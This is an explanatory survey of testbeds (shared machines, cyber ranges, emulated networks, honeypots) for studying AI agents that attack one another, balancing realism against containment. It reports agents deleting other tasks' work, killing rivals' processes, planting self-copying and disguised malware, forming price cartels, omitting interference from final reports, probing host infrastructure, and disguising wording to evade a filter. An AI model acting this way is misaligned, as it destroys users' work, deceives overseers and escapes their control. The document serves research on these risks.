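# Testbeds for studying how AI agents attack and sabotage one another: realism and containment

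## What these testbeds are for and the ways to build them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by running commands and using tools. Companies and researchers now run many agents at once, often on the same machines, and one agent sometimes damages another's work. To study when and why this happens, researchers use testbeds, which are environments where they can run agents and record what the agents do. A useful testbed resembles the real setting closely enough to bring out the behaviour. It must also be closed enough that nobody outside it is harmed, and meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet.

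Two agents share a server. Agent A has just finished downloading a large dataset. Agent B, told to install a software package, finds the disk full, so it clears the Downloads folder and installs the package. Agent A has to download everything again. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li et al., 2026) uses this case to introduce "destructive resource preemption", which means getting the resources for one task by terminating, overwriting, evicting or degrading a task that was there first. The paper tests 17 models on 268 conflicts of this kind, over resources including lock files, graphics memory and meeting rooms. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and left the earlier one broken. Because every case was designed to produce a conflict, the paper presents this figure as a stress-test result, not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use.

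Under their definition, two tasks collide when C_A + C_B > C_R, where C_R is the capacity of the shared resource, C_A is the part that the first task occupies and C_B is the part that the second task needs. For a lock or a network port, which has no meaningful capacity, a collision means that the two claims cannot both be met. Either task would succeed alone, and an agent that runs into the other task can always stop and ask its user. In the benchmark, however, the first task is an ordinary program rather than a second agent, so it never retaliates. Studying what happens after the first attack requires an agent on each side.

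### What counts as destructive behaviour

Destructive agent-to-agent behaviour means one agent damaging, disabling, locking out or starving another agent or its work. The definition is based on effects and leaves motive open, because motive has to be measured separately. Xie and colleagues found deliberate interference in 57.1% of the runs they could judge, more than the 44.5% in which the takeover succeeded, since an agent can try to push another task aside and fail.

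In the mildest form, one agent seizes a resource, as B took A's disk space, and the damage is a by-product. In sabotage, the agent intends the damage, for example by stopping a rival's processes or corrupting its files. Lockout removes the other agent's access to the work but may leave the work intact. Both sabotage and lockout appear in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), where three agents had orders to rewrite one program in three programming languages.

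In the same research, agents exhausted a shared service. They had to get jobs through a queue of finite bandwidth and had no way to agree on turns. They set up background programs that polled the queue 30 times per second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. No agent attacked another, but each did what seemed best for its own jobs, and together they starved one another of bandwidth.

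Code or instructions can also spread from agent to agent. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, put six agents on a coding project in one sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They gave one agent a prompt designed to pass on an ideology, and that agent could reach the others only by direct message. An agent counted as infected if its own memory file came to clearly advocate the ideology. Harmful ideologies spread less well than benign ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it nearly immune, so the researchers rate the risk as real but limited for now. In one example, though, agents that had taken up an ideology of AI supremacy dropped the coding task and began probing for information about the cloud platform that hosted their sandbox, which suggests that attacks between agents and containment problems may occur together.

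*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collusion from two failures of cooperation, miscoordination and conflict. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically in secret and at the expense of a third party. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal cannot align their actions to reach it. Conflict is defined broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly overlapping goals that could be better for one of them without being worse for another. Most destructive behaviour is conflict under these definitions. However, if agents A and B work for one person, who wants both the dataset and the package, the lost download is miscoordination.

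One testbed may well show both conflict and collusion, because a setting in which agents can affect one another permits either. Researchers who count only broken processes will therefore miss collusion. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game, in which sellers with identical wholesale costs each try to maximise profit. With a private channel, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a business contest called Vending Bench Arena in which Claude, Anthropic's model, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training against exploitation by other agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left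 that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Training agents to resist exploitation can thus make them treat other agents worse.

### Why tests of single agents are not enough

Developers mostly test models individually, and Hammond and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the results carry over to groups. The simplest is that agents can combine what each is able or willing to do. They cite an experiment in which a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few were used to write vulnerable code. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, so testing them separately would have suggested little risk. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, because the experimenters could give the hard but harmless parts of the work to the capable model and the objectionable parts to the weaker one.

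Agents that work well separately can also fail when they have to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which call for pulling over to the opposite side. Untrained versions of the model failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. In a third experiment, a small model trained on documents that described how to manipulate language models had to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. It never tried manipulation when it had been led to expect a human scorer, but it tried in 4% of cases when it expected another model to do the scoring.

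The experiments show that a group can fail even when each member passes its own test, and that how a model treats people is a poor predictor of how it treats machines. They do not measure how often such failures occur. The models were weak by present standards, and the driving experiment trained its models to be incompatible.

Copies of a model also tend to behave alike. In an early version of a game-building exercise, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate code branches the same name. A name clash is fairly harmless, but when many agents make the same bad decision about a scarce resource, they can fill a queue with 2.4 million requests.

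Groups of agents do not always produce surprising results, however. Anthropic set 45 agents with a shared forum to look for software flaws and compared them with agents that worked separately. In the code that both searched, the two methods found flaws at about the same rate for the amount of computing used, though they mostly found different ones. Anderson accepts that tests of a single agent might in theory bring out the same bad behaviour, but argues that they cannot show how a larger group would develop. Writing eighteen months after Hammond and colleagues, he still found only one multi-agent evaluation in developers' published model reports, apart from some basic ones for Claude Opus 5.

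### The parts of a testbed

The harness is the software that connects the model to its surroundings by giving it a prompt, tools and a loop of actions. Xie and colleagues ran the same models on the same cases through two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode. In 17.9% of the comparisons, the agent interfered deliberately under one harness but not the other, even though the average rates for the two harnesses differed by only 1.5 percentage points. A result therefore applies to a model and harness together, and results from a testbed with an unusual harness may not apply to the agents people use.

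The harness usually runs inside a sandbox, which is usually a container or a virtual machine. Programs in a container have their own files and processes but share the core of the operating system with everything else on the computer. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. Containers start faster and cost less to run, but virtual machines isolate the agent from its host more strongly. The choice also determines what agents can do to one another. Two agents in one container may be able to delete each other's files directly, while agents on separate virtual machines have to go through a network, a shared account or a message.

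Containment is the set of measures that keep the effects of a test inside the testbed. A large part of it is controlling egress, the network traffic that leaves the testbed. Scope is the rule that sets which systems and actions an exercise permits. Each can fail without the other. An agent that attacks the scoring system has gone out of scope without leaving the testbed, and an agent that follows its instructions exactly may still leave the testbed if the containment barrier has a gap.

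Many security tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player must break into a target to retrieve a hidden string. Scoring is easy because the player either retrieves the string or does not. However, the format gives the agent permission to attack, so it is poorly suited to testing whether an agent would attack unasked.

### Real, emulated and simulated components

Every testbed replaces some of the world with something artificial. Network researchers faced the resulting choices long before language-model agents existed, and the options described in *An Integrated Experimental Environment for Distributed Systems and Networks* (White, Lepreau and colleagues, 2002) still apply. A live network is realistic, but experimenters cannot make it behave the same way twice. A simulation replaces real software with a model of its behaviour, which gives control and repeatability but loses accuracy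 because the model leaves things out. Network emulation falls between the two by running real software over an artificial network whose links, delays and addresses the experimenter sets. White and colleagues combined all three approaches in their facility, Netbed, because they considered each valuable but inadequate alone.

It is hard to know in advance which omissions from a simulation will matter. *A Survey of Cyber Ranges and Testbeds* (Davis and Magrath, 2013) gives this as an argument for emulation, and adds that an emulated network can be used to check a simulated one. Testbeds commonly combine the two. LARIAT, an American system covered in the survey, runs real applications but simulates the office workers who use them, with statistical models choosing each user's next action.

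Language models have since expanded what a simulation can include. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), a language model simulates 30 online services with a total of 914 tools, writing each service's replies and tracking its state. Programmers don't have to build the services, and nothing is sent to real ones. Coded imitations fail where their programmers neglected something, but a language model introduces a new kind of error. It can write a plausible reply that the real service would never give, and an agent may then exploit a weakness that exists only in that reply.

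### The main kinds of testbed

A cyber range is a closed network of real or virtual machines built for practising attack and defence. The name comes from the shooting range, and the first customers were largely military. Davis and Magrath say ranges are needed because tests on a working network endanger its services and are hard to repeat, while the small closed networks that most organisations could afford were too simple for the results to apply to real networks. They cite an estimate of US$130 million for the American National Cyber Range, which was meant to imitate the public internet. A much smaller range at a Canadian military college needed one full-time employee to maintain seven physical machines.

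The term "cyber range" describes a facility's purpose and "network emulation" describes a method, so both can apply to the same facility. An emulated network need not involve any attack. It lets the researcher decide which machines can reach which others, how fast and over what route, and then change one of these while holding the rest fixed. Running many virtual machines on each physical one saves hardware, but Davis and Magrath judged in 2013 that beyond roughly ten, competition for the hardware begins to distort the experiment. That number will have changed since. The distortion would be especially unwelcome with agents, because an accidental memory shortage might start the fight that the experimenter hoped to observe under controlled conditions.

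A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any use of it is worth recording. Some honeypots are complete machines, and others are thin imitations that respond only to the first few requests. Davis and Magrath describe a test network with four complete machines and a fifth that ran up to 1,024 thin imitations. Because a honeypot can face the open internet, it can catch agents that strangers have sent, which a closed range cannot do, but this also means the researcher can't control which agents come or why. Researchers keep more control in a live laboratory, where they deploy their own agents in a working environment with real accounts. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, a chat server and their own virtual machines, and saw unsafe practices pass from one agent to another.

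A simulated internet consists of imitation websites, registries and services that respond to an agent as the public internet would. Operators of cyber ranges have long wanted something similar. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the American standards agency NIST, lists simulated traffic and copies of web pages, browsers and email as the "Internet level" of a range. Agents demand more of the simulation than human trainees do, because they look up documentation, install packages and follow links at speed, and may infer from a missing page that their environment is artificial.

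The table compares these testbeds, along with the single shared machine from the disk case. Its cost and repeatability entries are rough because both depend a lot on the testbed's size.

| Testbed | What is real | Whom the agents meet | Cost | Repeatability | Typical way of leaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared machine | Operating system, files, processes | One another, or programs already at work | Low | High | Internet access left open for installing software |
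| Cyber range | Operating systems, applications, sometimes hardware | Other agents, human players, scripted users | High | High if staff reset it between runs | A wrongly configured link to an outside network |
| Emulated network | The software, but not the links | Other agents at addresses the researcher assigns | Moderate to high | High | The connection through which staff manage the machines |
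| Honeypot or live laboratory | Nearly everything, including outside connections | Strangers, or invited people and their agents | Low for a decoy, high in staff time for a laboratory | Low | A captured decoy turned on third parties; messages to real people |
| Simulated internet | The agent and its own machine | Imitation sites and services | Low to moderate | High with coded rules, lower with a language model | A request that no imitation answers and that goes to the real site |

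Repeatability in the table refers only to the agent's surroundings. A language model can act differently each time under identical conditions, so researchers need many runs even on a perfectly repeatable testbed. When an event happened once and cannot be staged again, they can use resampling, which means re-running the model from a chosen point in the recorded run, often after editing what it has seen. This recovers some of the control lost in a live setting.

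### Fidelity against containment

Fidelity is how closely a testbed matches the real setting in the respects that affect behaviour, so a testbed can be crude in most ways and still have high fidelity. Some crude features do affect behaviour because they cause evaluation awareness, which is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. An agent that thinks its rival is fake may behave better than it would towards a real one. It may also behave worse, if it concludes that nothing it breaks belongs to anybody.

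The obvious remedy is to add more of the real world to the testbed. An open internet connection lets agents install what they normally would, real company names make a scenario credible, and real services give realistically messy responses. But each of these additions also gives agents a way to affect systems outside the testbed. An agent that can download a package can also send data out, and if the connection is open, an agent told to attack a fictional target with a real company's name may attack the real company. Anderson recounts that in 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked an actual company, Hugging Face, during evaluations.

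The tension between realism and containment predates AI agents. PlanetLab, a research network that Davis and Magrath surveyed, ran experiments on 1,143 machines at 545 sites connected by the ordinary internet. It offered real hardware at a realistic scale without the expense of a separate laboratory. Davis and Magrath still doubted that such networks were suitable for testing attacks, because so little separated the experiment from the live network it ran on. Shapira and colleagues used virtual machines to keep agents away from the researchers' own computers, but the agents could still install packages and use outside services, so the setup protected the computers' owners better than it protected outsiders, such as people who received the agents' emails.

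How much outside access an experiment needs depends on the behaviour being studied. Filling a disk, disabling an account or flooding a queue works the same way on a machine with no outside connection, and instructions can spread through a team of agents that have contact only with one another. A closed testbed may lose little when studying these behaviours, provided that the agents find it credible. The case for a live connection is stronger for studying agents that strangers have built and sent, because researchers cannot supply those themselves.

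## Experiments on shared machines

Researchers can study conflict between agents with only a few virtual machines and instructions that the agents cannot all carry out. Two studies from 2026 did this. Anthropic put an agent on every side and followed each conflict for hours. Xie and colleagues set single agents against ordinary programs in hundreds of short conflicts. Their design shows less about how a conflict develops but much more about what started it.

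### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic started three copies of one model, each running in Claude Code on its own virtual machine. A fourth virtual machine held a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on the server. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the backend in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

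All the Claude models in the experiment soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They were wrong at first, since the others were only following their own orders, but the assumption became true once the sabotage began. Agents disabled one another's accounts on the shared machine and wrote programs that repeatedly searched for a rival's processes and stopped them. They also planted malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent, and some of their malware copied itself.

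The agents' plans sometimes included disguise. An Opus 4.6 agent intended to pass off its own version of the backend as a rival's, and an Opus 4.8 agent made a process-killing program look like a routine system monitor. An agent that hides what it is doing presumably expects the other side to object, so these acts are hard to explain as careless side effects of the migration.

Some agents hesitated. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access and called the idea "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against the prospect of an endless struggle that would leave the system unusable for everyone. The remark suggests that the agent believed its rivals were real co-workers, or at least reasoned as if they were.

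Each of the three agents ran on its own virtual machine, so an agent that a rival locked out of the fourth machine kept running and could look for a way back in. If all three had run on one machine, the first to stop its rivals' processes might have ended the conflict within minutes, leaving little to learn about escalation or reconciliation.

Anthropic does not describe how it isolated the four machines from the outside. This is an important omission because the experiment produced self-copying malware, which could spread through any connection the testbed left open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* makes a hardened sandbox the default for cyber evaluations, with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model. The migration experiment doesn't seem to need more access than that, but anyone repeating it would have to design the containment from scratch.

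### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force when one agent locked the others out, for example by removing their administrative rights or blocking their logins. It ended in passivity when all agents but one gave up and refused to go on. It ended in a truce when every agent agreed to stand down or to some other arrangement. Anthropic counted all other episodes as unsettled.

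Mythos 5 ended 98% of its 120 episodes in a truce. Most episodes with the two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended by force or were among the dozens that never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

The 98% can mislead because, in some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, and only then was the lockout undone and a truce reached. Anthropic notes that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. Such an episode counts as peaceful if it is scored by its ending, but hostile if it is scored by its worst act. The damage done before the truce may matter more than the truce itself to someone whose work was on the shared machine.

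The agents acted on their apologies. Those that made peace left notes in text files or alongside their code changes, removed their own malicious programs, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a background program that it had hidden from the others.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled their conflict without involving a human, by agreeing to a contest that the fastest version of the backend would win. The Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing the measure to suit itself. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, conceded the codebase and abandoned what their users had asked for. This fits Anthropic's definition of a truce, since every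 agent agreed to it. But the three agents had decided among themselves which user would get what he wanted, so a high truce rate is weak evidence that agents leave such decisions to people.

A truce also depends on whether agents can tell an honest message from a trick, especially after they have disguised code as one another's. In a separate test, Anthropic had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Anthropic did not warn the agent that any scout might be unreliable, but the agent could compare overlapping reports. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Better judgement about whom to believe may explain some of Mythos 5's truces, but Anthropic did not test this.

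The rivals in each episode were copies of one model, so Mythos 5 agents offered peace only to other Mythos 5 agents, which could make agreement easier. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude. A truce needs every agent's consent, so a single agent that keeps escalating can prevent one. Episodes that mixed Mythos 5 with Opus 4.6 would show whether the newer model can calm an aggressive rival or can make peace only with copies of itself.

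### Conflict without an opponent

An agent in the migration experiment could eventually work out that it had rivals, whereas the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue had only the queue itself as evidence of others. A single program polling 30 times per second would need about 22 hours to send the 2.4 million requests in that run, so they probably came from many programs running at once. Anthropic does not say how typical the run was.

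Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for using the queue, but adds that the forum's success would depend on the agents' prompts and motives and on the model's inclination to cooperate. Another of its experiments supports that caution. Agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Although the agents could talk to one another, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which reduced everyone's reward.

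Agents can share a system without colliding. In Anthropic's game-building exercise, teams of 10 to 80 agents shared a code repository for twelve hours. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed many conflicting changes and abandoned a large part of this work. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files.

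Much of the fighting in the migration experiment probably happened because, unlike a game, a backend that has to end up in one language cannot be divided into parts. But Anthropic reports no comparison episodes in which the three agents had compatible goals, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the contradictory orders from the effect of simply finding unfamiliar agents on the same machine.

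### One agent against an occupied resource

*ClashBench* controls what causes a conflict but does not let the conflict play out at length. Xie and colleagues call the existing work the incumbent task, A, and the new work the requested task, B. They start A, let it do something useful, and then give the agent its instructions for B. The agent has the privileges to inspect, change or stop A, but it cannot tell from these who owns A or whether it is allowed to interfere. The researchers' ideal agent would first try to complete B without affecting A. If it could not, it would explain the problem and leave the decision to the user.

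Suppose a disk has 100 gigabytes of usable space. A has downloaded an 80-gigabyte dataset, and B has to install software that needs 30 gigabytes. The two tasks conflict because C_A + C_B = 110, which exceeds the capacity C_R = 100. The agent installing the software is only 10 gigabytes short. It might clear its own temporary files, find a smaller version of the software, or ask. If it deletes the dataset, it frees eight times the space it lacked and destroys everything A has done.

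Of the 268 cases, 248 concern computing resources such as files, memory and network ports, and 20 come from daily life, where the contested resource might be a family car or a calendar. In some kinds of conflict, the agent gets an error message and has to do something. In others, nothing stops the agent, and it has to notice for itself that somebody else is using the resource.

### Checking that the conflict is real

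An engineered conflict can fail for mundane technical reasons. The software might be impossible to install, the download might have crashed before the agent started, or the installation might fail because of a missing file rather than a lack of disk space. In each case, the researchers would learn nothing from the agent's behaviour about how it treats a competing task.

Xie and colleagues therefore ran every case without an agent first and kept it only if it passed four checks. In the disk example, they would work as follows:

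1. With the space free, B installs its software successfully.
2. A starts, stays healthy and measurably occupies its 80 gigabytes.
3. While A holds the space, the unchanged B fails because the disk is full.
4. After A releases the space, the same B succeeds again.

The checks turn the suspected cause on and off while B stays the same. If only the third check passed, B could still be broken, or A could have disrupted something besides the disk. The fourth check rules out lasting damage of that sort. For resources that have no size, the researchers look for other evidence that they are occupied, such as which process owns a lock.

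The checks show that A blocks B, but not that the agent has to choose between them. Some cases may have a harmless way around the conflict. The daily-life cases have none, because the researchers built them so that only one side could have the resource. It would be useful to know whether a careful agent could complete both tasks in each case, because destroying A for convenience is a different failing from destroying it when the only alternative was to disappoint the user.

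Each case then went through a trial with an agent. It stayed in the benchmark only if the environment and A started correctly, the agent finished and left a complete record, the scoring programs returned usable results, and the agent could not reach the hidden files used to set up and grade the conflict. An agent that read those files could learn how to pass. GPT-5.6-Sol, which wrote the cases, had up to five rounds to repair any that failed, and the researchers discarded those that still did.

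The researchers applied similar checks to every run in the main experiment. Each run began in a fresh container with A already running and healthy. They excluded any run in which the environment failed to start or a grading program crashed, because A could survive such a run and make it look safe.

### Two measures of harm

The successful preemption rate is the share of runs in which B succeeds and A fails its health check. Two scoring programs, one for each task, determine this without assessing the agent's intent. The deliberate interference rate is the share of runs in which the agent intentionally acted against A or the resource that A held. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, classified each run using its complete record. The researchers checked 50 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 49, but with a sample this small, the model's true accuracy could still be about 90%.

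Neither measure covers all the damage. A run in which the agent destroys A's dataset and then fails to install the software does not count as successful preemption, because B did not succeed. If the agent destroyed the dataset by accident, the run does not count as deliberate interference either. Readers who mainly care whether existing work survives would also need the share of runs in which A failed for any reason. The researchers could calculate this from the health checks they already ran.

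The table gives the average of both rates for each kind of conflict.

| Kind of conflict | Example | Deliberate interference | Successful preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive overwrite: an agent can replace shared data without getting an error | Configuration file | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Lease or lock: a task has explicitly claimed the resource | Database lock | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Name collision: only one task can use a name, path or address | Network port | 84.0% | 48.6% |
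| Elastic capacity: both tasks can run, but more slowly | Processor time | 27.3% | 13.9% |
| Quota exhaustion: a limited pool is too small for both | Disk space | 51.0% | 46.5% |

Agents were most likely to interfere over names and least likely over elastic capacity, perhaps because a slow program creates less pressure to act than one that cannot start. Interference over names also failed unusually often to produce a takeover.

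Successful preemption can also be more common than deliberate interference. In quota conflicts, Qwen3.7-Flash in Claude Code achieved successful preemption in 50.0% of runs but interfered deliberately in only 21.1%. In over half of its successful preemptions, it apparently broke the other task unintentionally. A limit on how much of the resource each task could use might have prevented that damage, whereas better intentions would not have.

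### What the agents knew

Across the 30 combinations of model and harness, the rate of successful preemption was 44.5% overall, ranging from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code. At least one agent completed a takeover in 203 of the 268 cases, so a handful of badly designed cases cannot explain the overall rate. The rate was lower in the daily-life cases, at 26.9%. In one of them, Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's regular meeting to free a room for a client, then told the user only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations.

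The agent explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. Xie and colleagues found deliberate interference in 68.5% of these runs, compared with 36.1% of the others. Some difference is inevitable, since an agent can hardly target an obstacle it hasn't noticed. Still, the figures make it implausible that more observant agents would generally leave the other task alone. Telling the user didn't help much either. In runs where the agent reported the conflict, it had already interfered before the user could decide in 65.6%, and it stopped to let the user choose in only 19.4%.

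However, an agent can recognise an obstacle without understanding what it is. A GLM-5.3 agent found a sound file that a live recorder was still writing to, dismissed it as a "stale" placeholder and replaced it with its own file. A Qwen3.6 agent also described the memory held by two training jobs as "stale", and killed both jobs. Each of these runs counts as deliberate interference because the agent meant to remove what was in its way, whether or not it believed that anybody would miss it. The rate of 57.1% therefore measures intentional acts against another task's resources, not intentional harm.

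### Added instructions and missing reports

Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with one of two short instructions added. In the first, Preservation, they told the agent that it was in a shared container and should "avoid affecting existing processes or workloads". Deliberate interference fell by 6.9 percentage points, to 49.9% of runs, and successful preemption fell by 5.9 points, to 38.2%. In the second, Permission, they authorised the agent to stop local processes if the task required it. Interference rose by 7.7 points and successful preemption by 6.1.

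Neither instruction made agents much more likely to recognise the conflict. Preservation made them act alone less often and refer the conflict to the user more often, while Permission had the reverse effect. This suggests the instructions changed what agents did about a conflict. However, the researchers ran most combinations of case and instruction only once, and they caution that firmer causal claims would need repeated trials.

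Preservation describes the container as shared and Permission describes it as isolated, which complicates the comparison because the two instructions also differ in what they allow. An agent told that it is alone in an isolated container has some reason to think that its actions won't harm anyone else. A cleaner experiment would vary the description and the permission separately. It is uncertain how much the description alone would change, because Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

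The rise under Permission may also include acceptable behaviour, because the judge was told to count an intervention as deliberate interference even if the user had authorised it. An agent that stops a process after receiving permission is arguably behaving well, at least if the permission was meant to cover that process. Responsibility for the damage to A therefore differs between the two conditions, even though the damage is the same.

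Xie and colleagues examined whether agents admitted what they had done in runs with both deliberate interference and successful preemption. In 31.9% of these runs, the agent's final message reported success and mentioned neither the conflict nor the intervention. Even a vague remark about freeing an occupied resource counted as disclosure. However, only the final message was considered, so the 31.9% could include runs in which the agent had mentioned the conflict earlier.

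The paper calls these omissions "deceptive concealment", which goes further than the evidence. An agent might not mention a deleted file because it wants to hide the deletion, or because it considers the file unimportant. If agents were mainly hiding what they knew to be forbidden, omissions should be more common under Preservation than under Permission. The rates were 32.8% under Preservation and 31.2% under Permission, a difference too small to give that explanation much support. Either way, users cannot rely on the final message to learn that another task has failed.

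### From an engineered conflict to ordinary use

The share of an organisation's agent runs that break another task while completing their own is the product of two rates. The first is the share of runs that meet a conflict over a resource, and the second is the share of those conflicts in which the agent causes this outcome. ClashBench puts a conflict in every run by design, so it measures only the second rate, and only for its own collection of cases. If one run in 10,000 met a conflict and the second rate were 44.5%, about one run in 22,000 would end with a broken task. That is rare for any single user, but an organisation with a million runs a day would have about 45 broken tasks daily.

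The value of d depends on which conflicts occur. Suppose that 80% of an organisation's conflicts concern processor time or other elastic capacity and 20% concern locks. Weighting the benchmark's rates by these shares gives 0.8 × 13.9% + 0.2 × 54.5%, or about 22%, half the overall figure. An organisation that records how often its own tasks compete, and over what, could make this correction. It should also consider its agents' permissions, because the agents in ClashBench could stop other tasks without approval, and d would presumably be lower where agents cannot.

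Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes fights between agents as very rare in ordinary use of Claude by the company's own staff, occurring in well under 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. The company found a single case, in which several Mythos 5 agents had mathematics problems to solve. A faulty setup sometimes started them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on their use of the model. Many of them killed the agents they shared resources with, and tried to avoid being killed themselves by using disguised names and decoy processes.

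The low rate does not contradict ClashBench, because the rate's denominator includes all the monitored work in which agents had nothing to fight over. It is therefore better evidence about c than about d. In the one setting where the conflict arose, many agents used force. One faulty setup is too little to estimate d from, but it shows that destructive behaviour can occur without a researcher writing contradictory orders. Anthropic says that behaviour seen in real use inspired the migration experiment. This case closely resembles the experiment, although the company does not identify which case inspired it.

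ClashBench could get closer to a fight between agents by replacing the incumbent program with a second agent, which could restart its work, move it elsewhere, complain or retaliate. The researchers would lose some control, because a program occupies its resource in the same way every time, while an agent may give it up or use more of it before the experiment begins. They would have to check during every run that the conflict still existed. They could keep the ordinary program as a baseline to learn how much of the damage comes from the initial takeover and how much from the response to it.

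Mythos 5 was the model in the accidental fight, yet it later ended nearly all of its episodes in the migration experiment with a truce. Different versions of the model might account for some of the contrast, but the agents' beliefs may also explain it. In the migration experiment, they came to understand that their rivals had conflicting orders. In the accidental fight, some agents wrongly concluded that an automatic safeguard was killing them because of certain words in their reasoning, and they began to disguise their vocabulary. They could not propose a truce to other agents while they blamed a filter for the attacks.

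## Cyber ranges and emulated networks

Cyber ranges let researchers build custom networks of separate machines, where each agent can watch its own logs, change passwords and block the others' traffic. However, in most current ranges an agent is instructed to attack, so the results are better evidence of what agents can do to one another than of what they would do unasked.

### How a range is built

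A cyber range is made up of hosts, the real or virtual machines on its network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents on a network that imitates a technology company's, with about 20 hosts divided into seven segments. An attacker can reach some segments from outside the network but others only from a machine it already controls, so the layout determines how many machines it has to take over before it reaches anything valuable.

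The hosts run ordinary services, such as mail and a central directory of 22 user accounts. The builders then plant weaknesses, which determine the skill the range tests. In this network, the weaknesses were mostly unchanged default passwords and passwords that worked on more than one machine. The attacking agent took over 11 hosts without exploiting any software flaws, so its success is not evidence that it could find new ones.

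A realistic range also needs background users, or at least the traffic they would generate. Without them, a defending agent can treat any unfamiliar connection as an attack, and some attacks become impossible. On another network in the same research, an agent sent 21 deceptive emails and got no response, presumably because there were no users to open them.

Researchers need one set of logs from the imitation company's own monitoring, which agents can read and change like any other part of the network, and a separate set that agents can't reach. An agent's own account is a poor substitute for the protected logs. Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) found this in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* when they had attacking models check their own progress. A separate model rated the models' explanations for caution on a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.92 when they reported failure and 0.70 when they reported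 success.

Researchers have to reset the whole testbed after each run because an agent may leave behind changed passwords, new accounts and broken services, any of which could alter the next agent's behaviour.

### What emulation reproduces

Much of this method goes back to Emulab, the University of Utah facility that White and colleagues later extended into Netbed. A researcher wrote a script describing the machines and links needed. The software picked machines from a pool of 168 PCs, loaded their operating systems and configured the switches so that each machine could reach only others in the same experiment. It could set up or dismantle an experiment in a few minutes. Each PC had five network connections, one of which was reserved for control and data collection to keep that traffic separate from the experiment's.

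Emulab imitated a long-distance link by placing another PC between two machines, which delayed data by a set time, discarded some of it and limited the transfer rate of the rest. A 15-megabyte file would take at least 80 seconds to cross a link limited to 1.5 megabits per second. Researchers could make bandwidth scarce and see how agents behaved when one agent's transfer delayed another's.

Emulation reproduces real software along with its timing and faults. White and colleagues describe a machine that slows down because its hardware keeps interrupting the processor, which a simulation may leave out. In the ranges of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Windows workstations crashed during one exercise, and a defending agent locked itself out of a machine by blocking all traffic to it before adding an exception for itself. A simulator with a single "secure this machine" action would probably never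 produce that mistake.

Emulation mainly leaves out the internet's scale, outside users and real consequences. A range with 30 hosts is large by current standards but tiny compared with the internet. Everyone on it is part of the experiment, and no customer loses mail when a server fails. Netbed partly addressed the lack of scale and outside users by adding about 40 machines at 30 sites around the world, which had full internet access by default.

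Access to the live internet would be hard to justify for experiments with malicious code. *Design, Deployment, and Use of the DETER Testbed* (Benzel, Braden and colleagues, 2007) describes how DETER adapted Emulab's design, strengthening its isolation and containment for security experiments. The two facilities reproduced networks in largely the same way, but DETER gave up direct access to the live internet in return for safety.

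### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven automated systems attacked one another's software for just over nine hours without human help. The contest is the clearest precedent for machines attacking one another in a closed environment, although the systems were not language models.

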